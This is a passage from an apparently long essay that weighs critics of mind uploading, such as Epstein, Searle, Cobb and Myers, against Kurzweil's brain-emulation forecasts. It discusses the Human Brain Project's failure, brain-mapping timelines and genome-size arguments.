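Epstein also argues that even if a computer simulated the state of every neuron, the pattern "would mean nothing" outside the body of the brain that produced it. He says that a brain has no on-off switch and maintains a mind only while it is alive.

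For some operations on the aorta, the body's main artery, surgeons cool the patient to about 18°C and stop the circulation, often for half an hour. The brain's electrical activity also stops. Patients who recover well still have their memories and personalities, so these must survive in the brain's lasting structure. But the tissue stays alive throughout, so this doesn't show that a scan of a dead brain would capture everything.

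Epstein also cites the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who argued in *The Future of the Brain* (2005) that a snapshot of a brain might be meaningless without its owner's entire life history. That would matter to someone trying to understand the snapshot, but a person can run a copy without understanding it. The six-unit network recovers pattern A from its weights even if the person running it doesn't know what A is or how it got there. A life history affects what a brain does next only through the traces it has left in the brain, the body and the surroundings.

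Epstein's best point is about the body. The law that describes a governor covers the engine as well as the arms, and the rule a fielder follows depends on his legs. The roadmap's assumptions partly allow for this, since they accept that an emulation may have to reproduce some, but not all, of the body's workings. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes a psychologist at Georgia Tech who fully expects uploading one day but says that "we're nowhere close". He thinks an uploaded brain would need all its usual inputs, including simulated senses and movement. People who lose all movement and feeling below the neck remain themselves, so a mind can survive the loss of many of the signals between brain and body, though nobody knows how much it can lose.

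A snapshot could also leave out parts of the brain itself. In *Reconstructing a brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2015), Myers describes how researchers stained a small piece of brain to trace its wiring. The stain preserves the shapes of the cells but changes their chemistry, so a lot of molecular detail is lost and the researchers can only infer how the cells behaved. Epstein mentions more than 1,000 proteins at each synapse. At one byte per protein, recording their states at 100 trillion synapses would take 10<sup>17</sup> bytes, or 100 petabytes. A large data centre can store that much, but nobody has a way to measure all those states in a single brain.

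In Inner Cosmos' *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle?* (2025), a podcast with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, Cobb said that brains and machines "are a different order of thing". Some people recover abilities after a stroke because other parts of the brain take over, he said, but if he took the microphone out of his computer, no other part would do its job. This is a good reason to think that a fixed wiring diagram is not enough. However, a simulation can change its own connections, so a copy of the brain could rewire itself if it included the brain's rules for doing so.

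### Searle's review of Kurzweil

In April 1999 John Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books, a book in which Ray Kurzweil predicted that within a few decades people would have their brains scanned and their minds moved to better hardware. "We will be software, not hardware," Kurzweil wrote. For the sake of argument, Searle accepted everything Kurzweil said about the growth of computing power and what computers would be able to do, but he disputed Kurzweil's account of what such machines would be.

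Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the thing itself. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach couldn't digest a pizza, he argued, and a simulation of a conscious brain need not be conscious either. Kurzweil had tried to answer this objection by noting that implants already do the work of some nerve tissue, so surgeons might replace the rest bit by bit without the patient losing consciousness. Searle replied that this abandons the main thesis of Kurzweil's book, because if an implant works by having the right physical effects, a person isn't only software.

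Searle also held that computation exists only "in the eye of the beholder". In his view, a calculator's changing voltages count as addition because people interpret them that way. Chalmers's conditions are a good answer to this, since the voltages would have changed in the right way for other sums too, however anyone interpreted them.

He had a stronger case against a mistake in Kurzweil's account of the Church–Turing thesis. Kurzweil wrote that, according to the thesis, all problems a human can solve reduce to algorithms. The thesis covers only problems that have an algorithmic solution, whereas Kurzweil's version would have given him the procedure premise without further argument.

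Searle did not dispute Kurzweil's claims about abilities, so his objections mainly threaten the promise that a copied person would survive. He wrote that to build a conscious machine, one should first work out how the brain causes consciousness and then build something with an equally effective mechanism, much as engineers built the artificial heart. So someone can deny that the mind is a program and still think people could reverse-engineer the brain. But Searle rejected the schedule, because "we have very little idea of how the brain does it".

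### Rival dates

Kandel's estimate of "a hundred years" was for understanding human memory. Epstein thinks even that is "overly optimistic", and cites Kenneth Miller of Columbia University, who suggested in *The New York Times* that it will take "centuries" just to work out how neurons connect. But Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist who builds models of brain circuits, also said in that article that he saw no reason in principle why scientists in the very distant future could not reconstruct a mind from a brain.

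Other people who accept the information-processing view give similar dates. SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019) quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who says that no law of physics prevents uploading but that working out the details may take centuries. SelfAwarePatterns gave the same estimate in *The feasibility of mind uploading* (2015), a reply to Miller. So a long estimate doesn't indicate that someone rejects the computer comparison.

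Past brain mapping gives a rough check on the forecasts. Researchers had mapped a worm's 302 neurons by 1986 and a fly's 140,000 or so by 2024, so the number of neurons mapped doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, reaching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take another nineteen doublings, or about 82 years, which would put a full map at around 2106. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, and mapping has sped up lately. But even a full map would not explain how the brain works, so this calculation does not support a forecast of 2029.

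The forecast date for copying a brain also depends on how much detail the copy needs. The 2008 roadmap estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain. It gave 2019 for a model of spiking neurons, 2033 for one that includes the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell, and 2111 for one that follows single molecules. The 2019 date was too early, since the first supercomputer to reach the 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second that the roadmap required did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. If Bell is right that every detail in a brain can matter, the forecast moves from this century into the next, even with the roadmap's optimistic prices.

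### What the Human Brain Project shows

Epstein's main example of neuroscience gone wrong is the Human Brain Project, a $1.3 billion programme that the European Union launched in 2013. As he tells it, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist based in Switzerland, convinced officials that he could simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023 and that this would revolutionise the treatment of Alzheimer's disease. Less than two years later the project had become a "brain wreck", and Markram had been told to step down. The project ended in 2023, having produced brain atlases, software and shared computing services but no simulated human brain.

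The neurosurgeon Henry Marsh (2020), in *The mysteries of the brain*, called the project "infamous for promising much that has yet to be delivered". But he also warned against concluding that a problem is impossible because it is very difficult.

We learn little from a missed date about whether the brain processes information, because the project would almost certainly have missed it either way. Suppose Markram had no chance of success if the brain doesn't process information, and one chance in a hundred if it does. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing him fail, lower the probability that the brain processes information from 50 per cent to 0.99/1.99, or about 49.7 per cent.

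The reasons for the failure are more informative. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow scope and poor management. Peter Dayan, who then ran a computational neuroscience unit in London, called the attempt to build such a large simulation "radically premature". He and many of the signatories thought of the brain in terms of computation, but they objected that nobody yet knew enough to fill in the model.

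The reconstruction that Myers described supports that complaint. The researchers found that they couldn't predict which cells connect from how close their branches pass. Without a complete wiring map, modellers have to guess at connections, and closeness was an obvious basis for guessing. The project's trouble is therefore good evidence about the schedule and about the danger of building a model before collecting the data, but it is almost no evidence for Epstein's view.

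### How far the critics weaken Kurzweil's forecast

Even if the brain has methods, an extraction forecast is weaker if collecting more data won't reveal them at a predictable rate, and the critics make a strong case that it won't. If Brette is right, recordings mainly help experimenters get better at matching activity to stimuli. Jonas and Kording had perfect data about a chip and still could not recover how it worked.

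Cobb's example in Inner Cosmos is the lobster's stomach, whose rhythms come from about thirty neurons. The neuroscientist Eve Marder has studied these neurons for her whole career, and she knows which genes they use and which chemicals they respond to. According to Cobb, she still can't explain why the circuit produces its two rhythms rather than others that the models allow, or predict what will happen if she alters one part. If decades of data on thirty neurons have not been enough, growing data on billions of neurons is a poor reason to expect success in 2029.

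In this made-up example, changing the date affects the forecast far more than doubting that the brain has algorithms. Suppose someone gives procedure and separability a 90 per cent chance each and discoverability 80 per cent. If all three hold, she gives the 2029 date a 5 per cent chance. The forecast then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 3 per cent. If Epstein persuades her to halve the chance she gives procedure, the result falls to about 1.6 per cent. If she instead changes the date to 2100 and raises the 5 per cent to 60, the result is about 39 per cent.

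Kurzweil's best reply is his theory that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm. He told O'Keefe that each person's hierarchy of patterns is "built from our own thoughts", which also answers the uniqueness problem. The best evidence for the theory is the brain's flexibility, which Cobb uses against the computer comparison. Eagleman pointed out that when surgeons remove half of a young child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, the other half takes over most of its work. One would expect this if different parts of the cortex learn in much the same way. But surgeons rarely do the operation after about age eight, so the parts don't stay interchangeable, and structures outside the neocortex may work quite differently.

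Kurzweil has also argued from the size of the genome. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 million bytes. He estimated that compression would reduce this to about 50 million bytes, and that half of that concerns the brain. This leaves 200 million bits for 100 trillion synapses, or one bit for every 500,000 synapses. The genome is therefore too small to specify each synapse, so it must encode rules by which they develop and learn.

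In 2010 Myers attacked this argument in a post called "Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain". He objected that genes act only through proteins and cells that interact as an embryo grows, so the genome's length doesn't show how hard the brain is to understand. Kurzweil replied that he was only estimating how complex the brain's design could be, and that researchers would learn the design by studying brains. His argument is some evidence that the rules are short, but short rules can take a long time to find. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but people watched the planets for thousands of years before he wrote it down.

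Six years later Myers rejected Epstein's essay too, because he thinks people do have internal representations. The two rejections are consistent, since whether the brain processes information is a separate question from when anyone will work out how it does so.

The AI systems of 2026 learned to write essays and computer programs through training, without anyone first extracting the brain's algorithms. That counts against the SelfAwarePatterns blogger, who doubted in 2015 that machines would seem like minds before people understood natural ones. But the systems are weak evidence about how brains work. Francis Crick, who turned to neuroscience after helping to discover the structure of DNA, complained to the designers of early neural networks that brains don't use backpropagation, the training method that sends a correction signal back through a network's own connections. Lillicrap and others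 have since suggested how brains might do something similar. In Quanta Magazine, the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI research as finding "new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but not for the reason he gave in 2005, which relied on brain scans.
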